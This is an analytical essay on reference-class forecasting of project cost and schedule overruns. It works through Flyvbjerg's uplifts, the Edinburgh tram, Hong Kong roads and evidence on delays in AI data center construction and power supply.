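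Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% uplift for an investor with many projects, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others. For a single project with no other source of money, he recommends 80% or more. But the 50% uplift is the median overrun, and the total cost of many projects depends on the mean. The two are close for railways, where the mean is about 45% and the median about 40%, but far apart for nuclear plants. The median overrun of the 194 plants in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) was 68%, while the mean in the 2026 dataset, which has almost the same number of plants, was 120%. An investor who added 68% to each of many nuclear budgets would expect to have only about three-quarters of the money needed.

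Adjusting for the details of a particular project can reintroduce the planners' optimism. Flyvbjerg would therefore accept a lower uplift only from managers who have evidence that they estimate significantly better than their colleagues did on the earlier projects.

### Moving a forecast toward the average

British uplifts treat every project in a class alike. The older procedure of Kahneman and Tversky also uses what the forecaster knows about the particular case. The forecaster makes an intuitive estimate, I, and finds the class average, m. The corrected forecast is

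m + ρ(I − m)

where ρ is the correlation between such forecasts and the outcomes. If past forecasts have been useless, ρ is 0 and the best forecast is the class average. If they have been perfect, ρ is 1 and the intuitive estimate stands.

Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books sell 4,000 on average. Few publishers know their own ρ, so they suggest asking how often the publisher could correctly predict which of two new books would sell more. Guessing would be right half the time. If the answer is 80%, then ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. People tend to overestimate ρ because they remember the times a strong first impression turned out to be right.

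Flyvbjerg and colleagues applied the formula to a railway in 2009. If the intuitive estimate is $4 billion, similar railways cost $7 billion on average and ρ is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7), or $5.2 billion. The British uplift that leaves a 50% chance of overrun is 40% for rail, which would raise the same $4 billion to $5.6 billion.

The formula corrects for reading too much into the details of a case, but it removes only part of a general bias toward low estimates. Kahneman and Tversky assume that intuitive estimates are as spread out as the real outcomes and have the same average. Suppose instead that planners typically estimate $5 billion for a railway that ends up costing $7 billion. With ρ at 0.6, the formula raises the estimate to only $5.8 billion. The uplift method corrects this bias better because it uses data on planners' past errors.

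Kahneman and Tversky also give a formula for the range of likely outcomes. Under standard assumptions, the range for a single case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the class. A correlation (ρ) of 0.4 therefore narrows the range by only 8%, and one of 0.6 by only 20%. Without such a calculation, people make their ranges far too narrow. When people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, the value typically fell outside more than 25% of the time.

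### Which projects belong in the class

Choosing the reference class takes the most judgment. The publisher in Kahneman and Tversky's example could compare a new book with others by the same author, others on the same topic or all hardcover novels. The author's earlier books are the most natural comparison, but there may be only three. Most of the thousands of hardcover novels have little in common with the new one.

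Major roads in Hong Kong form a narrow reference class. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) uses records of 25 roads that each cost more than HK$100 million. (Hon was the territory's permanent secretary for public works.) It excludes projects that started before 1993, when the government introduced a new way of assessing risks, because estimates became more accurate around that time.

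| Stage of the estimate | Cost uplift, 50% | Cost uplift, 80% | Time uplift, 50% | Time uplift, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted in principle | 13% | 44% | 26% | 75% |
| Funds earmarked | 7% | 34% | 22% | 53% |
| Ready for tenders | −1% | 14% | 8% | 26% |

If planners expect a road to open four years after it is accepted in principle, they would need to set a deadline of about five years for an even chance of opening on time, and seven years for an 80% chance. By the time a project is ready for tenders, the typical cost estimate is accurate, but the typical time estimate is still somewhat too short.

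These figures are less exact than they look. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had usable cost data for only 18 roads at the earliest stage, so a few projects with large overruns determine the 80% uplift. A standard small-sample calculation from the 18 results gives a range of 29% to 68% for the true figure.

A broader class of 863 roads in 34 countries was also available. Their average cost overrun was 20%, compared with 11% in Hong Kong, and their average delay was 38%, compared with 58% in Hong Kong. A Hong Kong planner who used the broader class would probably have budgeted too much money and too little time. But neither difference in averages was statistically significant, so Hong Kong's roads may be typical and only look different because the sample is small.

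Statistical tests can help a forecaster decide which project types to pool, but they are weak when data are scarce, which is when pooling is most needed. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*, by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, built a reference class for Switzerland's planned underground store for radioactive waste. The consultancy had cost data for only 22 waste stores, a few of them not quite finished. Tests found no significant difference in overruns between the stores and nuclear power plants, so it pooled the two and rejected underground mines. Based on the pooled class, the budget would need an uplift of 67% for 50% certainty of covering the cost, and 202% for 80% certainty.

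With so few stores, a test can easily miss a real difference. The median overrun was 40% for the 11 high-level waste stores and 73% for the 11 stores holding waste that is less radioactive, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.52). Neither kind of store differed significantly from the 11 shallower mines, whose median overrun was 33%. Pooling the stores with those mines would probably have produced lower uplifts. The client, a Swiss energy foundation, had already called for a surcharge of 100% on the official estimate instead of 30%. That is a reason to check how much the uplifts depend on the choice of reference class, though it doesn't make the choice wrong.

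The fusion industry has no finished power plants. *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) describes how programs such as STEP, Britain's planned prototype plant, correct their plans using the records of other projects that seem similarly new and complex. These projects include conventional nuclear plants, large scientific facilities such as the CERN particle-physics laboratory, space missions and major transport projects. Woodruff and colleagues accept that the risks may not carry over between fields, but see no other practical way to base the correction on evidence.

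The expected overrun depends heavily on the proportions of such a mixture. In the 2026 dataset, nuclear plants overran by 120% on average and railways by 39%. A class made up equally of the two would have a mean overrun of about 80%, but if only a quarter of the projects were nuclear plants, it would be about 59%. The data don't determine which mixture is right for a fusion plant. But a forecaster who rejects every class, as Locatelli does for radically different reactor designs, has only the planners' own figure, and using it means assuming no overrun.

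When no similar projects exist, the record of easier ones may still provide a minimum for the expected overrun. In 2004 the Swedish government needed to know how much money the nuclear industry should set aside for dismantling its plants, which no country had yet done on that scale. Flyvbjerg thought he couldn't help because he had data only on transport. The official in charge proposed using the transport overruns as a minimum, assuming that dismantling reactors would be riskier, and raising the payments as evidence came in.

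Critics have found that a bad choice of class can undo the method's advantage. *The C-BA method* (2025), by Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues, summarizes several such studies. In one, by Zani and colleagues, reference-class forecasting became the worst way of setting a contingency when the class was not specific enough. In another, Themsen followed an infrastructure project whose experts selected the class using their own biased judgment. A planner who wants a low figure can therefore get one by choosing a class of projects with small overruns, and the result will look objective. Publishing the uplift from two or three plausible classes would make this harder to hide.

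### The belief that one's project is unique

Managers who think their project has no precedent won't look for similar projects to compare it with. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) asked the managers of 219 IT projects how far they agreed, on a scale of one to ten, that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Managers rated 28% of the projects seven or higher. Each additional point was associated with a cost overrun about 5 percentage points larger, so projects rated ten overran by 45 points more on average than those rated one. Of the projects rated ten, 37% went more than 75% over budget.

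The researchers then searched a database of 6,219 other projects and found a precedent for each of the 59 with the highest ratings, in the same organization or at least the same industry. Five of the 59 were banks' projects to comply with new regulations. Each bank had done similar work before, and every other bank in its jurisdiction was introducing the same rules at the same time. A manager at a logistics company had given a ten to the installation of standard warehouse software. He explained that it was unique because nobody had yet used the software in the Czech Republic, but the company had already installed it at nearly 1,000 other sites.

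Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that believing a project is unique causes overruns, because managers who see nothing to learn from others don't learn. They found that a project's complexity, political sensitivity and shifting requirements had no significant effect of their own. But the overruns could also cause the belief. A manager whose project is in trouble has a reason to call it unique, and the article does not report when the managers gave their ratings. The search for precedents is stronger evidence that managers overrate uniqueness, but it shows only that somebody had done similar work, not that the earlier project's overrun was a good forecast of the later one's.

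When no whole project is comparable, Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest dividing it into parts that are. An executive at an international bank told them that teams with supposedly unique programs could still ask others how long it had taken to set up a test environment or move data to a new system. Kahneman and Tversky made a simpler suggestion, to ask an expert by what percentage a new product will exceed its budget instead of what it will cost. An expert estimating the cost thinks about the product's components, but is more likely to think of other products that went over budget when estimating the percentage. Percentages also allow comparisons between projects with very different absolute costs.

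### Tests of the method's accuracy

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference-class forecasting with two common alternatives on data from real projects, and found that it performed best for both cost and time. The alternatives were Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain item and adds them up, and earned value management, which projects the final cost and date from the progress so far.

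Results from Australia are less favorable. Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010), in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches?*, studied a state road authority that set its contingencies within ranges based on past performance and checked each estimate against historical data. They compared its road projects with two other groups of Australian projects.

| Method | Projects | Average error | Standard deviation |
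|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges based on past projects (roads) | 36 | 9.7% under budget | 14.5% |
| Conventional fixed contingency (construction) | 38 | 3.9% over budget | 10.1% |
| Separate modeling of each risk (water) | 11 | 3.5% under budget | 6.0% |

Liu and colleagues' figures suggest that the road authority's approach was less accurate, in the usual sense, than the conventional one. Combining the average error with the spread gives a typical error of about 17% for the roads, 11% for the conventional projects and 7% for the water projects. Liu and colleagues call the road authority's approach more accurate because its projects were less likely to go over budget, but it avoided overruns largely by budgeting too much.

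The three groups differ too much to show which method works better. The conventional figures come from a survey that only 41 of 200 project managers returned, and the managers counted budget changes agreed with the client as part of the estimate. A single team estimated all 11 water projects, and the road authority used only parts of reference-class forecasting. Still, the study is a useful warning that an estimate can be too high, which ties up money that could have paid for something else.

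Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested their Hong Kong uplifts by removing one road at a time, calculating the uplifts from the other 17 and checking whether they would have covered the missing road's overrun. The 50% uplift was enough for 9 of the 18 roads and the 80% uplift for 14, or 78%, which they took as evidence that the class was robust. But the test could hardly have failed, because any 18 different overruns would have given 9 for the 50% uplift and 14, or very nearly that, for the 80% uplift. The 50% uplift is the ninth-smallest overrun among the other 17, which covers the missing road's overrun exactly when that overrun is in the lower half of the 18. A real test would apply the uplifts to roads planned afterwards.

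Britain has the longest experience with the method. It made the method mandatory for major projects in 2003, according to *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park 2021). The practice has not caught on in the United States, Park writes, although the American Planning Association recommends it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that the method led to the cancellation of several British projects, and that those that went ahead had smaller overruns than projects without the correction. They give no figures for this, but they quote a transport official who told them in 2012 that costs were under control and the uplifts had become too high.

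An uplift is based on how far planners' past estimates were off. If planners respond by making more realistic estimates, the method has succeeded, but the old uplift overcorrects and has to be recalculated, as the Hong Kong study did by leaving out the years before 1993. The uplift can also turn out too small. Promoters who know that an official will add 40% to every railway estimate can lower their own figure to offset it, and a uniform uplift doesn't change which of several competing estimates is lowest.

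HS2 is evidence that a government can adopt the method and still badly underestimate the cost of its largest railway. Flyvbjerg and colleagues name HS2 as a user of the method, and *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* cites it as a project whose decision makers wanted no more than a 5% chance of overrun. Its current cost range is 80% to 100% above the one from 2020. It isn't clear which of its budgets, if any, met the 5% standard, and even with such a budget, one project in twenty should overrun.

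### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use of the British uplifts was in Edinburgh, in October 2004. The city's tram company estimated a base cost of £255 million for a proposed second line and added 25% for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Arup, which was reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail uplifts to the base cost instead. It got £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. Arup thought even these figures were probably too low, because the uplifts apply to estimates made at the decision to build and this one was made much earlier.

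The company did not keep the uplift through the next three years of planning, according to Flyvbjerg and Budzier's analysis for a public inquiry into the tram. In 2005 it classified the project as "standard" civil engineering, which meant a starting uplift of 44%, based on data from three road projects. It then reduced this to 24%, citing progress in managing 237 identified risks, although nobody could know whether the measures worked until construction began.

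By the final business case in 2007, for a line from the airport to Newhaven, the company had dropped the uplift. It relied instead on a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a contingency of 15% gave 90% certainty of covering any overrun. Based on the British rail data, the contingency should have been about 70%. Scotland's transport agency had called an earlier allowance of 12% optimistic, but the company replied that its contracts would pass much of the risk to the builders.

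The tram's cost overrun was 52% in real terms. If the baseline was the 2007 budget of £498 million, which included £49 million for contingency, the final cost was about 69% above the estimate without contingency. An uplift for 80% certainty would then also have been too small, though much closer than 15%. The line that opened in 2014 also stopped short of Newhaven, so these figures may understate the overrun.

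Edinburgh is therefore mainly a case of planners abandoning the method, so it is weak evidence against the method's arithmetic. It does show how a simulation can give a false sense of certainty. The company's experts supplied the probability and cost of each risk, and the simulation combined their judgments without correcting them. According to the Department for Transport, projects using conventional methods, including Monte Carlo simulation, have estimated the median or most likely outcome accurately. Flyvbjerg and Budzier find these methods weakest for the worst outcomes, which determine how much money a cautious owner needs.

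Following official guidance would not have kept the project within budget either. For a project at that stage, the guidance set the risk allowance at the average result of the simulation plus 6%. Flyvbjerg and Budzier calculate that this came to £72.6 million for the tram and a planned branch together, which is more than the company's £51.6 million but only about 14% of the base cost. The guidance was based on the assumption that careful planning removes most of the uncertainty before construction starts. Flyvbjerg and Budzier consider the 6% too low and unsupported by the data. Flyvbjerg has an interest in this conclusion because he designed the uplifts that the company did not use, but the calculation uses the project's own figures.

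### Will managers spend a larger budget?

An old objection is that contractors and managers will spend a reserve because it is there. If so, a realistic budget makes the project more expensive, and a budget that is too low helps limit costs. Some planners have told researchers that they underestimate costs on purpose to save public money.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that low estimates save nothing if they lead a government to choose the wrong project. This is a convincing reason to use the realistic figure when deciding whether to build, but it doesn't show that the manager should then be given the full amount.

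The limited evidence suggests that managers don't always spend their whole budget. About half of the Hong Kong roads cost less than their early budgets, including contingency. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this unusual and think it may reflect local management culture. The Australian roads finished almost 10% under budget on average. Neither result rules out waste, because a project can finish under a generous budget and still cost more than it would have under a tight one.

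The reserve is safer when the manager does not control it. For Hong Kong, Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose that the contract manager control a contingency of 10% and the project manager another 10%, while the department holds a further 20% for all its projects. In the British scheme that Flyvbjerg and colleagues described in 2009, a local authority had to pay at least half of any cost increase within an agreed risk allowance, and all of any increase beyond it.

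Holding the reserve centrally also makes it smaller. Suppose a department plans ten roads with base costs of HK$1 billion each. Hong Kong's uplift for 80% certainty is 44%, so reserving for each road separately would set aside HK$4.4 billion. The overruns averaged 11% with a standard deviation of 38%. If they are independent and roughly normal, the average overrun across ten roads has a standard deviation of 38%/√10, or 12%. A shared reserve of 11% + 0.84 × 12%, or about 21% of the total base cost, then gives the same 80% certainty for the whole program at HK$2.1 billion. The saving shrinks if the overruns are correlated or have a heavy tail.

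## AI data centers: promised dates and delivered capacity

Flyvbjerg and colleagues class data centers as modular but have no overrun figures for them yet, so most of the evidence on whether they open on time comes from companies that sell information about construction. Sightline Climate (2026), which tracks energy infrastructure, counted the data centers that ran late in 2025 and forecast how many would in 2026. Latitude Media gives more detail on Sightline's sample. SynMax, a satellite-imagery company, gave the Financial Times an estimate in April 2026, which Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* summarizes. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) takes construction schedules from the data firm Aterio and discounts them for delays. The worst figures are those Atif Ansar gave in Fierce Network's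 *Optimism could kill the data center boom*. Ansar led the study of dams and co-founded the scheduling-software company Foresight.

| Source | Method and sample | Result | What the firm sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | Announcements, permits and construction data worldwide, for sites over 50 megawatts (MW); 110 projects due in 2025, about 140 in 2026 | 26% late in 2025; 30–50% of capacity expected late in 2026 | Project data, to utilities and investors |
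| SynMax, in Tom's Hardware | Satellite images of US sites due in 2026 | About 40% expected to be more than three months late | Satellite tracking of construction |
| Goldman Sachs | Aterio's schedules for individual US data centers | 72% on time in the past; 50–60% of capacity expected on time over the next one to two years | Banking and investment research |
| Foresight, in Fierce Network | Private data from investors who finance data centers; no sample size given | Nine in ten late; average delay 34% | Scheduling software |

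Only Foresight's 34% measures a schedule overrun. The other figures are shares of projects or capacity that miss a date by any amount. Ansar said that a two-year project with the average delay takes close to three years, but a 34% overrun would make it 32 months. The 34% is between the average schedule overruns for public IT (24%) and large dams (44%). If it covers only the projects that ran late, the average for all the projects, late or not, is about 31%.

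Foresight's figure of nine in ten is hard to reconcile with Goldman's finding that 28% of the data centers due to open within four quarters did not open on time. Foresight may have counted even short delays, or measured them against builders' internal schedules, which can be tighter than the dates companies announce. Ansar also blames poor estimation more than power or supplies, a diagnosis that would encourage customers to buy Foresight's software. Goldman's 28% is close to Sightline's 26% for 2025, and the two firms use different data, so roughly a quarter is the better-supported figure for projects due within a year. Both firms forecast a worse record for 2026.

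### What Sightline counted

It is unclear whether Sightline's 26% refers to projects or to capacity. Latitude Media applies it to the 110 projects, but Sightline's own announcement applies it to expected capacity. The announcement adds that another 10% of projects pushed back their opening dates. If the two groups don't overlap and the late projects were of average size, about 36% of projects missed their original date.

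The sample probably overstates how late data centers generally are. Sightline tracks only projects announced since January 2024, so any project due in 2025 was scheduled to open within two years of its announcement. According to Goldman, a typical data center takes 18 to 24 months to build once the developer has permits. A data center announced in 2022 and due in 2025 would not be in the sample.

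Sightline's forecast that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 will be late also fits poorly with its other figures. It counted 16 gigawatts (GW) due that year, of which 5 GW was under construction and 11 GW had only been announced. It says construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, so at normal speed hardly any of the 11 GW could open by December, and about 69% of the total would be late. For the forecast to be right, another 3 to 6 GW must open in 2026, which means either that many developers will build unusually fast or that more than 5 GW was already under construction.

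In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) repeated the same forecast and attributed it to Currence, Sightline's new name. The figures of 777 tracked sites, 16 GW and 5 GW are unchanged, so the article is not a second count. Currence also claims in its newsletter, CTVC (*The IPO boom is back, baby!*), that roughly half of the announced US capacity will never be built. That claim is about cancellations and doesn't mean that half of the data centers under construction are late.

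### Announcements that were never realistic

In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that counts like Sightline's include projects nobody should have expected to open in 2026. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own model of data center construction. One of their examples is Data City, a 5 GW campus that was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026. Its developer's website had little on it besides a contact button, and satellite images showed no work on the land. Another company announced a 400 MW campus in June 2025, with the first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for customers and partners.

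Tracking errors can also make a reasonable plan look badly delayed. Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, planned a 1.2 GW campus but promised only 50 MW of it for 2026. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, some public estimates list the full 1.2 GW as due that year. If the first building opens six months late, those estimates will overstate the delayed capacity by a factor of 24.

Over six months, SemiAnalysis's own forecast totals for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build for themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for leased sites. Knuhtsen and colleagues present this as evidence that the serious projects are on schedule.

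SemiAnalysis's forecast can stay stable even when developers miss their dates, because it puts speculative projects in 2028 or later, whatever their developers announce. Such a project, announced for 2026 and opened in 2028, would be two years late in Sightline's count and on time in SemiAnalysis's model, and both could be right. A forecaster who uses announced dates needs to make a large correction for delays. SemiAnalysis's totals already include most of that correction, so applying it to them would count most of the delay twice.

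The small revisions also show only that the analysts' expectations had barely changed. Delays at some sites could have been offset by faster work or new projects at others. Knuhtsen and colleagues say they "successfully predicted" that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, would have 1.7 GW running by the end of 2026. They wrote this in June, before the outcome was known, so the prediction could only have matched CoreWeave's own guidance.

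Their claims about construction are better supported. They report that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction for their own use, which is more than Sightline found in total. The Register reported in June that the investment bank Jefferies counted 12 GW under construction out of 24 GW due in the United States in 2026. Data Center Frontier's *Reports* gives the property firm JLL's figure of 66 GW for North America, but that includes sites due in later years. Sightline counted in February and the others later, so some of the difference is new work. Still, a Sightline analyst told Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) that nearly 6 GW had opened in 2025 and that 2026 was on track to exceed that, which would be difficult with only 5 GW under construction.

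According to Goldman, announced capacity also overstates real plans because developers often apply in several regions at once and build only on the best site. If a company files for three campuses, intending to build only one, and opens that one on time, a simple count of filings would still show two failures.

### What had opened by June 2026

The final count for 2026 won't be available until the year ends. The closest thing to a test is SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, which checks a September 2025 list of 168 US projects. According to the industrial database company IIR Energy, these projects were due to add 11 GW by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 GW of that opened on time.

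However, about 10 GW of data centers opened in the United States by the deadline, because 5.3 GW came from projects that were not yet on the list. (The listed and unlisted projects add up to 10.8 GW, so SynMax presumably rounded.) Few data centers are started and finished in under ten months, so most of the unlisted projects must already have been under way. Half of the listed capacity was late, but the list's total was only about 10% higher than the capacity that opened. Halving the total to allow for delays would have produced a much larger error.

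The test also shows that an outsider can often tell which dates are unrealistic. SynMax records when a developer clears the land and puts up the first structure, then uses the speed of earlier projects to estimate the earliest and median completion dates. Of the 12 projects that had promised to open before SynMax's earliest date, all but one 30 MW facility were late. A larger group of 100 projects had promised to open before SynMax's median date, and 69% of their capacity was late. The figures imply that only about 9% of capacity was late among the other 68 projects.

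SynMax made these forecasts before the outcomes were known, which makes the test more convincing than the one on Hong Kong's roads. But the test covers only one list, and SynMax chose and scored it itself. Its forecasts for the whole of 2026 have been less steady. In April, SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) put the likely total at around 10 GW, out of more than 30 GW that developers had once claimed for the year. In July, SynMax forecast 14 to 16 GW and wrote that it had expected this all year. It contrasted its forecast with one of 21 GW, which it attributed to SemiAnalysis and IIR. If SynMax's July range is right, the 21 GW forecast will be 31% to 50% too high.

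Delays may become more common in 2027. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026), an analysis for investors, found that half of the projects once due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, about 18 months ahead. Many of those due in the last quarter of 2027 had not cleared theirs by June 2026. The analysis also found that several near-term projects were ahead of public expectations. It judged Microsoft's dates the most aggressive and Google's conservative, so applying the same correction to every company's dates would be wrong for both.

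More projects are also being canceled. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that an estimated $64 billion of planned US investment came to a halt in the third quarter of 2026. Sightline's February count had recorded only nine cancellations. Yet in October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* found that developers were still starting new sites rapidly. Both trends are possible if, as Knuhtsen and colleagues argue, most canceled projects had no equipment on order and no power connection. Canceling such projects reduces announced capacity but doesn't affect buildings that were about to open.

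### Late and still fast

The cloud company Nebius's campus in Vineland, New Jersey, shows that knowing a project was late can tell us little about how fast it was built. In March 2025 its developer, DataOne, planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months. DataOne had never built a data center in the United States, but it hoped to save time with precast concrete and factory-made sections. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed what happened from company statements and satellite images.

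- Late deliveries from suppliers turned four months into six.
- The shell went up quickly, but installing the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer.
- The first 25 MW was ready in about October 2025.
- In mid-December, workers were still installing the cooling units for the second 25 MW. The company had promised 100 MW by the end of the year.
- The full 50 MW was ready in January or February 2026, after ten or eleven months.

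The project took 2.5 to 2.75 times as long as the four-month plan, a worse overrun than the average for any project type in the record so far. DataOne had also given September 2025 as the target for 50 MW, and the project took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long as that six-month plan. Although it was very late by either measure, it was still faster than most data centers, which Goldman says typically take 18 to 24 months.

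SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) disputes the finish date. The firm flew a drone with a thermal camera over Vineland on March 9, 2026. The first 50 MW building looked complete, but its cooling equipment was cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet operating. The second was still a steel frame, although an industry database listed it as operational. If SynMax is right, even the first phase took at least a year. The two firms disagree about whether any of the site was running, but agree that Nebius missed its dates by a wide margin. Nebius has grown despite the delays. Its quarterly revenue had risen 571% by November, according to Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026).

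DataOne's four months would have matched the best-known fast build in the industry. Elon Musk's xAI says its first Colossus supercomputer in Memphis was running after 122 days. But xAI put Colossus in an existing warehouse, while DataOne had to construct its buildings. The 122 days show how fast a company can install power, cooling and chips once it has a building, and would be a poor baseline for a new campus.

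In 2025, Meta began installing chips in industrial fabric tents instead of waiting for its permanent buildings to be finished. One of these sites was the fastest of the 138 projects in SynMax's construction study. But Meta's 11 projects as a group were slower than the industry average, so a company's best site is weak evidence about the rest of its plans.

### Stargate in Texas and New Mexico

Stargate is the data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Two accounts of the same Financial Times report differ on what the developer promised at one of its sites, in Shackelford County, Texas, and so on how late the project is. Tom's Hardware reports that the whole 1.4 GW campus was due in the second half of 2026. In early April, satellite images showed six cleared plots and work on only one building, so the campus was too far behind to meet that date. LongPort's *Short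 on Power, People, and Equipment* gives that date for the first building only. SynMax thought that building could open in December at the earliest, or at the end of 2027 if work went at a typical pace, so the project could still just meet the date LongPort gives.

OpenAI and Oracle both said that their sites were on schedule. That may be true of their current schedules even if they first announced earlier dates. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* warns that companies announce opening dates years ahead and then quietly change them, and the firm now records both the original and latest dates. Not every change would be a delay. At one campus, SynMax expected the first unit to open six months late but the second more than seven months early.

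Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, faces a much longer delay. Under the public schedule, construction would start in late 2025 and operations a year later. In June 2026 Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues forecast 2029, which would mean the one-year project takes three to four years.

Permits are mostly the problem, rather than construction. The campus needs its own gas-fired power, and the applicants divided this into two plants, each of which would, by their estimates, emit just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that one could emit up to 521 tons and the other 388. After about 7,000 public comments, they ordered a hearing and postponed their decision. Oracle then switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons but still need gas from an unbuilt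 pipeline. The state land office refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May 2026 the federal energy regulator opened a full review of other routes.

Faster construction could not have made up for this delay, but an experienced planner might still have allowed for some trouble with permits. Local opposition seems to have contributed to years of delay in New Mexico. Knuhtsen and colleagues think such opposition rarely stops a well-funded project but often adds months to it.

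### Cost

Evidence on cost is much scarcer than evidence on dates, because private developers rarely publish both a budget and a final cost for the same building. The quoted cost of one Michigan campus rose from $7 billion to $16 billion, a ratio of about 2.3, compared with an average of 2.2 for nuclear plants. This is an overrun only if both figures cover the same work. The later figure may cover more buildings, or include equipment or financing that the earlier one left out. Without a breakdown of both totals, the increase can't be used to estimate how far data centers exceed their budgets.

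Plans for these campuses change considerably. OpenAI and Oracle spent months discussing an expansion of Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 GW to 2 GW, according to Sightline Climate's newsletter. They dropped the expansion in early 2026 after disputes over financing and repeated changes to OpenAI's forecasts of its needs. A cost quoted for Abilene during those talks could have been for either the 1.2 GW or the 2 GW campus.

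New chips can also force a redesign after work has begun. The data center company Core Scientific had planned to hand over 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025, much of it in Denton, Texas. The reasons it gave for delay included permits, bad weather, and a redesign to suit Nvidia's GB200, a new AI system that itself had design problems.

Owners may be paying extra to avoid delay, as Olympic hosts do. Ansar says a three-month delay can wipe out a data center's entire expected profit. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe inflated wages and on-site housing for workers in Abilene, and buyers who pay manufacturers in advance to keep a place in the queue. Goldman thinks heavy spending could shorten construction to as little as a year. A data center that opens on time may therefore have gone well over budget.

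### Modular buildings on bespoke sites

The speed of data center construction suggests that these projects are modular. In SynMax's study of 138 US projects due in 2025, the median construction time was five months shorter than in its older data, and large campuses were built as quickly as small ones. SynMax credits standard designs that developers can reuse without re-engineering them for each site. Larger dams, by contrast, tend to take longer to build.

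The comparison between large and small sites is weaker than SynMax suggests. Very large facilities made up 94% of the sample. If that is a share of projects, only about eight were smaller. SynMax also excluded extreme delays from its median. And a shorter building time doesn't mean that projects meet their promised dates, since developers can promise even shorter ones, as DataOne did.

Epoch AI times each site from the first visible work to the first power use, and then from first power to 1 GW, which suits a campus built in stages. When it sees a finished roof, it normally allows another 150 days for fitting out the interior and connecting the computers, and longer if cooling or power equipment is still missing. The delay at Vineland also came at this stage. The dates are approximate because Epoch AI infers a site's power partly from its cooling equipment, and the actual cooling capacity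 can be anywhere from half to twice its estimate.

Epoch AI's lead times for the largest campuses range from two years at Abilene to four or five at Hyperion, a wide spread for projects supposedly made of repeated units. Hyperion is much larger, which explains some of the difference, but the site also matters.

A data center campus meets some of the conditions for a modular project better than others. Developers have built many similar halls, and one hall can start operating while the next is under construction, as the first 25 MW at Vineland did, according to SemiAnalysis's timeline. But the halls usually share a power supply, and at the New Mexico campus one missing pipeline is delaying every hall. The equipment inside also changes with each generation of chips, so later halls may not be copies of earlier ones.

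The halls and the power supply therefore need separate estimates. For the halls, the record of recent data centers is a reasonable guide if the forecaster starts from visible progress on the site rather than from the announcement. A whole campus cannot be ready before its power supply, and forecasters should estimate the power date from the record of pipelines, grid connections and power plants, even when the halls are nearly finished.

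## Electricity supply and chip factories

A developer typically needs 18 to 24 months to build the halls of a data center, but the industries that supply its electricity and chips take longer to expand. A gas turbine ordered now will probably arrive in late 2029 or later, and a new chip factory takes three to five years to build and bring up to full output.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a 100 MW American data center worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay costs the owner $543 million, more than the $441 million cost of a doubling of electricity prices. A three-month delay costs $178 million, or less than 2% of the data center's value. Ansar's claim that three months can wipe out the entire expected profit therefore looks exaggerated for the big cloud companies. It may still be true of developers with large debts, which the model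 doesn't cover because it assumes that the owner pays in cash.

### Waits for connections, transformers and turbines

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data center takes 24 months on average from approval to running chips, though longer in California than in Texas. That average includes sites that generate their own power. New power plants also have to wait for grid connections. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American plants completed in 2023 had typically taken almost five years from requesting a connection to operating, compared with less than two years for those completed in 2008.

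A grid connection doesn't guarantee enough electricity. In December 2025 PJM, the largest US grid operator, failed for the first time to secure enough generating capacity. It fell almost 6.6 GW short of its reserve target for summer 2027, according to Gallino, a professor of operations at the Wharton School. Data centers in PJM's area are likely to add 5 to 7 GW of demand a year, while only 2 to 3 GW of new generation opens, so the shortfall could grow by 2 to 5 GW a year.

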